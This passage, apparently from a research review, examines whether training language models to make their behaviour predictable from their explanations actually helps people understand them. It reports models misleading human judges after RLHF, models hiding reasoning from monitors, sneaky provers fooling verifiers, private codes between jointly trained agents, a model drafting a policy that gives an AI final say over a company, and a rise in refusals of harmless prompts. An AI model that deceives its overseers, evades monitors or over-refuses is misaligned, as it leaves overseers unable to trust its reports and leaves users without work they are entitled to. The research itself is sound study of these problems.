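Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier didn't help, and generally lowered the scores. Explanations made the clearest difference on texts labelled with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own knowledge was less useful. But the results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. They may have read them and learned nothing new, for example because they already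 associated dentists with teeth.

To remedy this, the original protocol replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". The simulator then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation, whose only concepts were the class names. It linked "Class_0" to "surgeon", for example, but gave no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. This baseline beat every real concept method. Hiding the names in the explanations too would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a typical word can also reveal what a label means.

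They recommend including such a baseline in any test with hidden names, so that experimenters can see when leakage raises the score more than explanation does. They also advise using more cases that the task model gets wrong, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and reporting results separately for several simulators, preferably strong ones. Experimenters should repeat runs enough times to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect alongside its statistical significance.

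These measures reveal the problem, but they don't make a simulator use the explanation. Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without the explanation removes credit the explanation didn't earn. But if the simulator barely responds to explanations, this subtraction leaves almost every explanation with a training reward near zero, so the explainer learns little about which ones are better. Hase and Potts partly avoided this by looking for questions that the task model and the simulator would answer differently.

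The simulators in the 2026 study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Explanations can change what stronger simulators predict. *Would this change your answer?* found that confident but wrong explanations made these simulators less accurate.

### Signals that only the trained pair understands

A simulator can also read an explanation closely and find a meaning in it that no other reader would. This risk is greatest when the explainer and the simulator are trained together, as in the game Hase and colleagues designed in 2020.

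*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied the problem with a guessing game. A speaker model sees two cartoon scenes and sends a message about one of them. A listener model sees both scenes and has to pick the one the message is about. Both models earn a reward when the listener picks correctly, and both learn as they play. The experimenters then had people take the listener's place.

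One speaker started with 100 arbitrary symbols and no English. On difficult pairs of scenes, its listener chose correctly 98 per cent of the time, while people were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

Those messages were obviously not English. The more troubling speakers could send only captions people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When the speaker learned which caption to choose but both agents' image-recognition networks stayed fixed, the listener was right 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When those networks could change as well, the listener's accuracy rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent.

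In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene it meant, but the listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something more specific, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or even that one image was darker, and they call this change pragmatic drift.

This drift is hard to detect from the text alone. According to the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), most research on it relies on measures such as word overlap with human text or the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to a message. The message "Mike has a hat" would pass either check.

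Similarly, the explainer at the bank might write "income was too low" when income decided the matter and "income was insufficient" when a short credit history did. A simulator trained on thousands of these explanations could learn the difference and predict very well, even though an applicant would read both sentences the same way.

#### Fixed simulators

A simulator that doesn't change during training can't learn new meanings for the words in an explanation. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this with a listener trained beforehand on human captions. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the difficult pairs for this method and for joint training.

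| How the speaker learned | Joint listener | People | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions first, then reward, with a penalty for drift | 79 | 69 | 81 | 75 |
| Captions and reward together | 94 | 71 | 80 | 68 |
| Choosing among its own captions | 92 | 81 | 93 | 86 |
| Choosing captions by predicting the listener's choice | 83 | 86 | 88 | 87 |

People understood three of the four speakers better when the speakers had been trained with the fixed listener, though the gain for the last was only one point. They understood the second speaker slightly worse, and its listener still scored 12 points higher than people did. A speaker can still adapt to the peculiarities of a fixed listener, even though the listener can't adapt in return.

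#### Varied and unfamiliar simulators

Using several simulators should reduce the reward for exploiting such peculiarities, since a trick has to work on all of them. REMUL got slightly better results with three different simulators than with copies of the task model, which is consistent with this.

In Self-CTRL, Pres and colleagues used a jury of eight judges to decide whether a model's responses followed its stated rules. They told four judges to favour a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other four to reject one. These judges should disagree about whether a response follows a vague rule such as "be safe", but agree when the rule is precise.

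But all eight judges were the same 8-billion-parameter model with different instructions, and they missed some of the same problems. In one case, the trained model's rule for requests about AI identity and human control was a list of prohibitions, such as not explaining how to hack credit card systems. The model then wrote a policy that gave an AI assistant the final say over a company's priorities. All eight judges accepted the rule, even though they had instructions to reject any rule that didn't concern the topic of the request.

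A simulator that took no part in training is therefore a useful check. Pres and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict whether the model would refuse 400 new borderline requests. After training on explanations, the normalised simulatability gain rose from −9 to 81 per cent, so a simulator outside the jury could use most of what the explanations conveyed.

Even this simulator was not completely independent of the training. The experimenters had chosen their training settings using a small part of another test, in which Gemini wrote requests on either side of a rule. When experimenters use test results to decide which model to keep, the explanations can become fitted to that test too. A language model that wasn't used in training may also behave like the simulators that were, so it can't fully stand in for a human reader.

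### Behaviour that moves to fit the explanation

Suppose a bank's model weighs applicants' income, savings and credit history together but explains that it declines anyone with an income below 30,000. Training could make the model describe the other factors too, or it could make the model decline everyone with an income below that level, including applicants with large savings whom it used to approve. Either change would make the explanation a better guide to the model's decisions.

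Hase and Potts saw a mild form of this on two datasets, where the answers had simply become easier to guess. In Self-CTRL, the experimenters choose which side may change. To train the explanations, the method scores eight candidate rules against one response. To train the behaviour, it scores eight candidate responses against one rule. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

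At λ = 0 the method updates only the explanations, at λ = 1 only the behaviour, and in between both. Pres and colleagues tried 0, 0.5 and 1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training only the explanations produced the normalised gain of 81 per cent. Training only the behaviour lowered the gain to −29 per cent but made the model much safer, cutting its failure rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15 to 0.5 per cent. Training both gave a gain of 66 per cent and a failure rate of 3.5 per cent.

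Fitting behaviour to explanations made the explanations less useful. The untrained model's rules were vague, so following them mostly made it more conventionally cautious. Gemini could predict this behaviour without reading a rule. Its accuracy without one rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent, which left less for the explanations to add.

Subtracting the baseline therefore protects against behaviour becoming generic, but not against behaviour changing to fit an unusual rule. If a model starts refusing every prompt that contains the word "bomb", and no others, readers will make many mistakes without the explanation and none with it. The normalised gain is then 100 per cent, even if the model adopted the rule only because training rewarded it.

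#### Is a model that follows its own rules an improvement?

There is a good argument for letting training change the model's behaviour to match its explanations. People can inspect a written rule and object to it, so a model that follows one is easier to oversee than a model whose actual policy nobody has written down. The fall in harmful responses shows that the change can itself be an improvement. If the bank's model says that it ignores postcodes, the bank would presumably want training to make that true.

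But the "bomb" rule would also make a model easy to oversee, and it would be a poor policy because sensible judgement often depends on many details that are hard to put into a sentence. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to describe. In their experiment the side effects were modest. Accuracy on 200 exam questions stayed within about two points of the original, but the model refused 10 per cent of harmless everyday prompts after behaviour training, compared with 3 per cent after explanation training.

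Changing only the explanation can also leave unwanted behaviour in place. One user asked the model to look through applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit", and especially for minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model offered to help, contrary to its own rule against promoting discrimination. Explanation training removed the conflict by narrowing the rule to things such as recipes for explosives and instructions for suicide, but the model still offered to help. The new rule describes the model's behaviour more accurately, but an overseer who wanted less discrimination now has a weaker rule and the same behaviour. Behaviour training instead made the model refuse.

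The score can't show whether the model's explanation or its behaviour should change. Someone has to judge the policy separately, and compare the model's decisions before and after training to see what changed.

#### Training answers to agree with explanations

In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed the model's behaviour more directly. GPT-4 read a question and an explanation, then wrote related questions. Claude 2 answered them consistently with the explanation, and LLaMA-2 13B was trained on the results. The average precision of LLaMA's explanations rose from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent on the four training datasets and from 76.1 to 79.4 per cent on seven others.

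Some of the rise in precision had little to do with better explanations. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*, the model gave the two release years as its explanation both before and after training. But the precision of this explanation rose from 6 to 95 per cent, because after training the model's answers to related questions agreed with those years.

That change was an improvement because the years were right. However, in the paper's example, the method starts with the explanation that all birds can fly and generates the training answer that penguins can fly, which would make a model that learned it more consistent but less correct.

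On average, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, so such cases didn't dominate. Some of the improvement may be due to the two stronger models that wrote the training data. When LLaMA wrote all the data itself, using one dataset, precision rose by 4.4 per cent in relative terms but accuracy fell by 5.4 per cent.

#### Penalties for drift

The usual way to keep a model's behaviour from changing during training is to penalise it for diverging from the original model. The penalty grows as the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to each possible next word move further apart.

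*Would this change your answer?* tested this on Qwen3-8B while the model learned to predict the effects of edits found by CHIVE. The experimenters applied the penalty to ordinary conversations, using only 1 per cent of the training samples. The model's behaviour on other conversations changed little, about as much as it does when the weights are stored in 4 bits instead of 16. The penalty also preserved the model's ability to reason before answering, which training without the penalty damaged.

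The penalty did not make the model's predictions more accurate. But the experimenters had measured the correct answers on the original model, so drift could not have raised the score by making those answers easier to predict. The penalty is still useful because it keeps predictions about the original model true of the trained one. A developer could therefore add this kind of training at the end of the training process without undoing earlier work on the model's behaviour.

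#### Explanations that follow behaviour

Guo and colleagues found that a drift penalty can also help explanations match a model's new behaviour where it does change. Trained with such a penalty on labels based on its old behaviour, Qwen3-8B still described the new effects of exam hints better than the old ones. The same was true of its judgements about personal disputes and its refusals. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 82 per cent of the time for disputes and 63 per cent for refusals.

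Without the penalty, the result reversed. The model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations described the old model better than the new one.

The score could rise because the new behaviour is easier to describe. Guo and colleagues tested this on the exam questions by training a fresh copy of Qwen on labels from the changed model. The copy described the changed model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, as often as the changed model had described the original. The changed model described itself correctly about 88 per cent of the time, so easier behaviour doesn't explain its higher score.

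They also copied the model's activations between pairs of exam questions. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without a penalty. This suggests that the penalty makes the model more likely to use the same internal processes for answering and explaining.

The explanations even followed changes caused by other training. In one experiment, the model also learned answers to nonsense questions that it had no prior opinion about. It had no training in explaining those answers, but its descriptions of how a hint affected them were correct 90.5 per cent of the time. A model that hadn't learned the nonsense answers could predict them only at chance level. In another experiment, training on warm and empathetic conversations changed how the model responded to hints, and its explanations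 changed accordingly.

Developers may therefore not need new labels every time a model changes, but the labels have to stay reasonably close to the model's current behaviour. When the experimenters made 30 per cent of the labels wrong at random, the effect survived, but at 40 per cent it collapsed. Labels taken from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of examples, still worked to some extent, so random errors may do more harm than another model's systematic differences. Guo and colleagues say their account of when the effect appears is incomplete.

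The effect also does not show whether a change in behaviour is desirable. If training makes a model more inclined to flatter, accurate reports of this make the model easier to correct, but they do not themselves stop the flattery.

### Influences that the test never varies

Suppose the bank's explanations mention income, savings and credit history, and the test changes only those three. The model also uses postcode, which no explanation mentions. As long as the two applications in each pair have the same postcode, the omission doesn't lower the score.

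Adding some postcode tests may not lower the overall score much either. Suppose readers correctly predict 950 of 1,000 decisions when the other three factors change. The experimenter then adds 100 pairs that differ only in postcode, and the model changes its decision in 50 of them. Readers who trust the explanation predict no change every time, so they miss all 50 changes and are right only about the other 50 pairs. The overall score falls only from 95 to 91 per cent. An auditor would need to see the postcode result separately to learn that the explanations had failed completely on this factor.

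Pres and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied Self-CTRL to Qwen3-8B. The model complied with almost every request in the training data, so the data hardly tested its rules about refusing. A vague rule and a precise one could both fit a long list of compliant responses. The jury was nearly unanimous from the first step, and its consistency scores rose to about 0.8. But when Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse under its rules, the model often complied. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests close to the boundary, so that the model refuses some and accepts others, but they didn't test this.

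The opposite imbalance causes the same problem. Guo and colleagues note that when a model refuses nearly every harmful request, the label for almost every explanation is that removing the cue would change nothing. The explainer can score well by saying this every time.

Balanced data helps only with influences that somebody has thought to vary. Hase and Potts's training on planted cues worked very well on cues but barely helped on ordinary related questions. CHIVE covers a wider range of influences by searching for causes in real conversations, and training on its results did carry over to planted cues. But its investigators can test only the causes they think of.

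Researchers have found that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor judges suspicious can teach it to leave that reasoning out while continuing the behaviour. Rewarding disclosure gives the model the opposite incentive, but only for influences that the test varies. When the test removes a real influence, an explanation that mentioned it leads to a correct prediction and scores higher than one that hid it. But if postcode never varies, the bank's model gains nothing by mentioning it, and a respectable explanation that leaves it out can get full marks.

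One partial check is to keep some kinds of change out of training and use them only in the final test. Hase and Potts did this with six cues, and the model disclosed their influence too. But it learned little from cues that argue against an answer, so such success can be narrow. Pres and colleagues also found that explanations improved for request categories missing from training, but they did not try requests designed to expose a gap between a rule and the model's behaviour. They expect their method to miss rare behaviour that appears only after many samples, such as when an unusual prompt gets a model to drop its safeguards.

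## What people learn from the explanations

Most of the training and testing described so far used language models as simulators, but the auditor at the bank is a person. If explanations help one model predict another but don't help people much, a higher score doesn't show that the auditor would learn anything from them.

### How well models stand in for people

In their 2020 study, Hase and colleagues compared human readers with the simulator. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 examples from CommonsenseQA and SNLI. They predicted people's answers from human explanations, and the ST-RA model's answers from its own explanations. LAS needs three predictions for each example, so they gave 1,800 responses in total, and nobody saw the same example twice.

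The researchers and the T5 simulator agreed fairly well about which explanations leaked the answer (rank correlation 0.53), but less about whether an explanation helped (correlation 0.29). The table shows the number of examples at each level of benefit for each reader, scored from −1 to +1 as in LAS.

| Benefit for T5 | People: −1 | People: 0 | People: +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| 0 | 29 | 278 | 49 |
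| +1 | 5 | 104 | 50 |

Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, 104 made no difference to people, mainly because people could already predict the answer from the question. Of the 85 that misled T5, 56 made no difference to people. Explanations rarely helped one and misled the other, so the results from T5 mostly overstated how much explanations help or mislead people.

People were also better than T5 at predicting people, but worse at predicting models. The average difference in accuracy was 12.83 points. Unlike the researchers, T5 had trained on the answers it was predicting, but that can't explain why the researchers did better at predicting people. ST-RA had never trained against a simulator, so human and model readers differ somewhat even before such training can widen the gap.

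T5-Base is a small, old model. GPT-4 came closer to human readers, agreeing with annotators on StrategyQA about as well as they agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues found the same on Stanford Human Preference, where Cohen's kappa was 0.30 between GPT-4 and people and 0.27 between people. Between GPT-3.5 and people it was only 0.06. But a kappa of 0.27 is low, so it is an easy standard to match. The annotators had also passed an entrance test and followed detailed rules about what an explanation entails, so GPT-4 may resemble a trained annotator applying those rules more than an ordinary reader forming an expectation.

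Hong and Roth gave their volunteers simpler instructions in the StrategyQA study, and models' predictions matched the volunteers' poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same yes-or-no prediction as a person 60 per cent of the time without explanations and 59 per cent with them, where chance would give 50. A stronger simulator does not necessarily match people better, since GPT-4.1 averaged only about 57 per cent over the seven question sets in both conditions.

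### Experiments with human predictors

#### Older explanation methods

Hase and Bansal ran the first human experiments that isolated the effect of explanations on prediction. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions of how two small neural networks would behave. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

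The experiment compared LIME's weighted lists of features with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that would change the output. A composite explanation combined LIME with these three.

Participants predicted the network's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The network had got half of the original cases wrong, so knowing the right answer was no help. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the network's output.

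Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points, with a 95 per cent margin of 8.83, and the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactuals by 9.53 points, with a margin of 8.55. Hase and Bansal report 20 overlapping comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance. Combining all the methods into one explanation raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.33 points.

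One of the failures shows that readers need an explanation to cover changed inputs as well as the original. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was only the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and changed some others. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the new one. Similarly, a refused applicant who learns that "income was too low" still doesn't know whether a higher income would be enough.

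#### Predicting mistakes

An overseer may care more about whether a model's answer will be right than about what the answer will be. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, tested this with questions that take two steps to answer. One question asks who is the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded a certain company. They asked the model each step as a separate question, in this case who the businessman is and who his mother is, and used its answers as the explanation.

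Fifty participants judged whether the model's main answer was correct, which it was half of the time. They were right in 58.2 per cent of cases when they saw only the question and the answer, and in 63.5 per cent when they also saw smaller questions and the model's answers to them. Seeing the smaller questions without the answers didn't help. The answers helped by showing people more of the model's behaviour, which they could check for themselves, rather than the model's account of its reasons.

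#### Explanations from a large language model

Hong and Roth tested GPT-4's own explanations on 28 volunteers, all students with good English. Most used language models often, but only two knew much about explanation methods. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they did this again but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

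Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Each of the seven sets had 100 questions, so this is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth report no significance test. The largest gain was 6 points, on questions with added background facts, and there was almost no gain on questions written by language models.

Explanations seemed to help far more when the simulator was a model than when it was a person, but part of that difference comes from the scoring. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while people always had to choose. The table compares people with GPT-4.1, with results averaged over all seven question sets and both kinds of GPT-4 explanation.

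| Measure (%) | GPT-4.1 without | GPT-4.1 with | People without | People with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 65 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Right, of those answered | 84 | 87 | 61 | 63 |
| Right, of all questions | 55 | 72 | 61 | 63 |

Much of GPT-4.1's 17-point gain came from answering more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its gain would have been about 9 points. That figure is fairer to compare with people's gain, which was still smaller.

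The volunteers also wrote their reasons. They did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Sometimes a convincing detail led them to a wrong prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive explanation that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

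None of these explanations came from a model trained to make itself predictable. The OPeX user study tested such training on people and found a benefit over rival methods. Trained explanations could therefore improve on the small gains above.

### Approval is a poor guide to prediction

Asking readers whether an explanation is good would take much less work than testing their predictions, so Hase and Bansal had participants rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network had reached its output. For film reviews, the estimated change in prediction accuracy for each extra rating point was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income was similar. The true relation could be zero, or positive but small. The composite explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not reliably improve accuracy.

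Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate human and model explanations from 1 to 5, which gave 902 usable ratings. The ratings didn't follow the LAS scores of individual examples. On SNLI, leaking explanations that helped the simulator averaged 3.18, and leaking ones that made no difference averaged 3.25. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could read the answer from the explanation alone, which may be what raters were responding to. A model trained on such ratings could then do well by restating its answer.

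Chen and colleagues compared four explanations of each question, two from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4, and found a correlation of only 0.012 between plausibility and precision. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so careless rating can't fully explain the near-zero result. However, each precision score came from only about six follow-up questions, so one changed answer moves a score by about 17 points, and this noise would hide a modest relation. The study shows that plausibility is a poor substitute for measuring precision, but not that the two are unrelated.

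### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the programming task, a program needed to pass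 only the two easiest tests to earn the reward, because the students mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and sometimes cited invented statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. A model trained on true correctness instead became more accurate and misled people far less.

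In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of the reading result to faults in the set-up. The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could not tell whether an answer was right. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and training could reward only how an argument sounded.

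Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using the full stories and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though, so the missing text alone does not explain the original fall. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problems. They accept that optimising for feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

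So the table is weak evidence about RLHF in general, and stronger evidence about what happens when a reward measures how persuasive writing is but not whether it is true. A simulatability reward is safer in this respect, because the experimenter runs the task model and checks whether each prediction was right. An explanation that persuades the simulator of something false lowers the reward, provided the test includes a case where the false belief leads to a wrong prediction.

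### Training for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, asked whether training a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model rates as correct would also make its writing easier for people to check. The large model, called the prover, solves school mathematics problems with known answers, and the small one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct.

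As a baseline, they trained a prover only to reach the right answer. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became long and strange. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate. Yu and colleagues later found a related effect when the reader was a model.

The alternative is a game with repeated rounds. In each round the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Then the prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that group of solutions. The reward is

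- *V*′, if the score is above average and the solution suits the role
- −*V*′, if the score is above average and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if the score is average or below

Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.7 above average. Its reward is 0.7 in the sneaky role and −0.7 in the helpful role. The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's next round of training, so it trains on the mistakes most likely to fool it.

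Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, contractors judged its solutions as well as they had judged the untrained prover's, even though the trained prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only on correctness.

People benefited from training that involved only a small verifier, which is encouraging for anyone who uses a model in place of a human reader. The game worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, but went badly when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range or as large as the prover. The skill that makes a true solution clear can also make a false one convincing, and in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, the sneaky solutions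 seemed to become harder for people to spot.

A solution that is easy to check doesn't necessarily explain the model, a distinction Kirchner and colleagues also draw. A reader can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how the prover found it, and even a clear proof may not help them predict what the model will do with the next problem. The experiment supports using models as readers, but it doesn't test whether people can learn a model's behaviour from what it writes.

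### From a higher score to understanding

The case for training on simulatability rests on an argument with four premises:

1. If an explanation helps readers predict a model on cases they haven't seen, it gave them true information about the model.
2. The cases in the test represent the cases that matter.
3. The simulator used in training resembles the people who will read the explanations.
4. Being able to predict a model in this way amounts to understanding it.

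If all four are true, training that raises the score will help people understand the model.

#### Did the explanation convey something true?

This premise has the strongest evidence, as long as the experimenter subtracts a baseline and keeps the model's behaviour fixed. Explanations could not repeatedly improve people's predictions of the model's answers if they carried no information about those answers.

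However, the information people get from an explanation may not be what it states. If the bank's model decides by postcode, the only true information in "income was too low" is that low income and refusal go together. A code shared by the explainer and the simulator also conveys true information, but only to a reader who knows the code. Some helpful information, as with the reasoning about Wikipedia passages, is about the subject rather than the model.

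#### Do the tests cover what matters?

No general result supports this premise, because whether it holds depends on what the reader wants to know. Training on planted cues produced very large gains on planted cues and very small ones on related questions. Chen and colleagues say the language models that wrote their follow-up questions most likely missed some that an explanation could answer. They also didn't test whether more precise explanations help people find faults in a model, which is one of the uses they had in mind.

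The premise can still be true for a particular purpose, such as the auditor's search for discrimination by name or postcode. It's much harder to make it true for rare or unforeseen behaviour.

#### Does the simulator resemble the reader?

The evidence is mixed and mostly discouraging. GPT-4 agreed with trained annotators about what an explanation entails, and training a model to write output that small verifiers can check also helped human checkers. But when Hong and Roth asked volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, model simulators' predictions agreed with the volunteers' little better than chance, and the simulators gained much more from the explanations than the volunteers did.

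It isn't clear whether people respond to explanations more like weak simulators or strong ones. CHIVE-trained models wrote reports that helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. Such reports may likewise help newcomers but mislead experts who already predict well. A developer who wants to claim that the training helps people will have to test it on the kind of people it is meant to help.

#### Is prediction the same as understanding?

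Hase and Bansal take simulatability as a sign that a person understands why a model gives its outputs. But people can predict something without understanding it. In the classic example, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

The philosopher James Woodward offers a way to tell the two apart in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, an explanation lets us answer what-if questions about how the outcome would change if someone intervened on its causes. Holding the barometer's needle still would not prevent the storm, so the reading does not explain it. The drop in air pressure does, because without it there would have been no storm.

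By this standard, the type of test matters a great deal. If a model rejects applications because of postcode, the explanation "income was too low" is false, but readers can still use it to predict decisions on ordinary applications when income and postcode are correlated. They are using income as they would use a barometer, which predicts storms without causing them. Doubling the income while leaving the postcode alone exposes the false cause, because the decision stays the same. Counterfactual tests that change one possible cause at a time, or a chosen combination, therefore check whether readers can answer the kind of question Woodward has in mind, so success on them is evidence of some understanding as well as good forecasting.

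The understanding is limited to the questions asked. A reader may know how income, savings and postcode affect the bank's decisions without knowing how the model represents any of them. That reader could answer many what-if questions about changes to those inputs, but couldn't say what would happen if the bank retrained the model on new data, or if an engineer removed the internal feature that responds to postcodes.

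An explanation of a few sentences that supports correct predictions about many different changes to the input has to contain something like a general rule. A complete list of the model's decisions would answer every question about inputs without giving anyone insight into its policy, but nobody could write or read such a list for a language model. Knowing the rule is a useful kind of understanding for an auditor whose questions are about decisions. It may be all the auditor needs, though an engineer who has to repair the model needs more.

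### What a misled reader stands to lose

People may trust explanations more than the improvement in their predictions justifies. In Hong and Roth's experiment, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. No group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

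Misplaced confidence is harmful if it changes what people check. Suppose the auditor predicts 100 decisions and runs the model on any case that seems doubtful. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong predictions | 30 | 20 |
| Doubtful cases that the auditor checks | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong predictions found by checking | 27 | 5 |
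| Wrong predictions that remain | 3 | 15 |

With the explanations, the auditor made better predictions and ran 50 fewer checks, but left five times as many mistakes undiscovered. A simulatability score would measure only the improvement in predictions. The size of this effect is unknown because no study above measured how explanations affect checking. Experimenters could measure it by letting participants run the model whenever they are unsure.

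Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that how easily an explanation misleads someone also depends on their expertise. Technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a patient, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Failed explanations may therefore be hardest to detect for the people who have the most to gain from an explanation.

The consequences also depend on which explanations fail. Random failures make the auditor somewhat less accurate, but if explanations fail whenever postcode decides the outcome, the auditor misses the discrimination altogether, and every accurate explanation of an ordinary refusal gives another reason not to look for it. An applicant who believes that "income was too low" might spend two years working towards a better salary, then be refused again because of the postcode. A vague explanation would at least have given both the auditor and the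 applicant a reason to ask further. The auditor can limit the damage by running the model on a random share of cases, including those where the explanation seems to leave no doubt.
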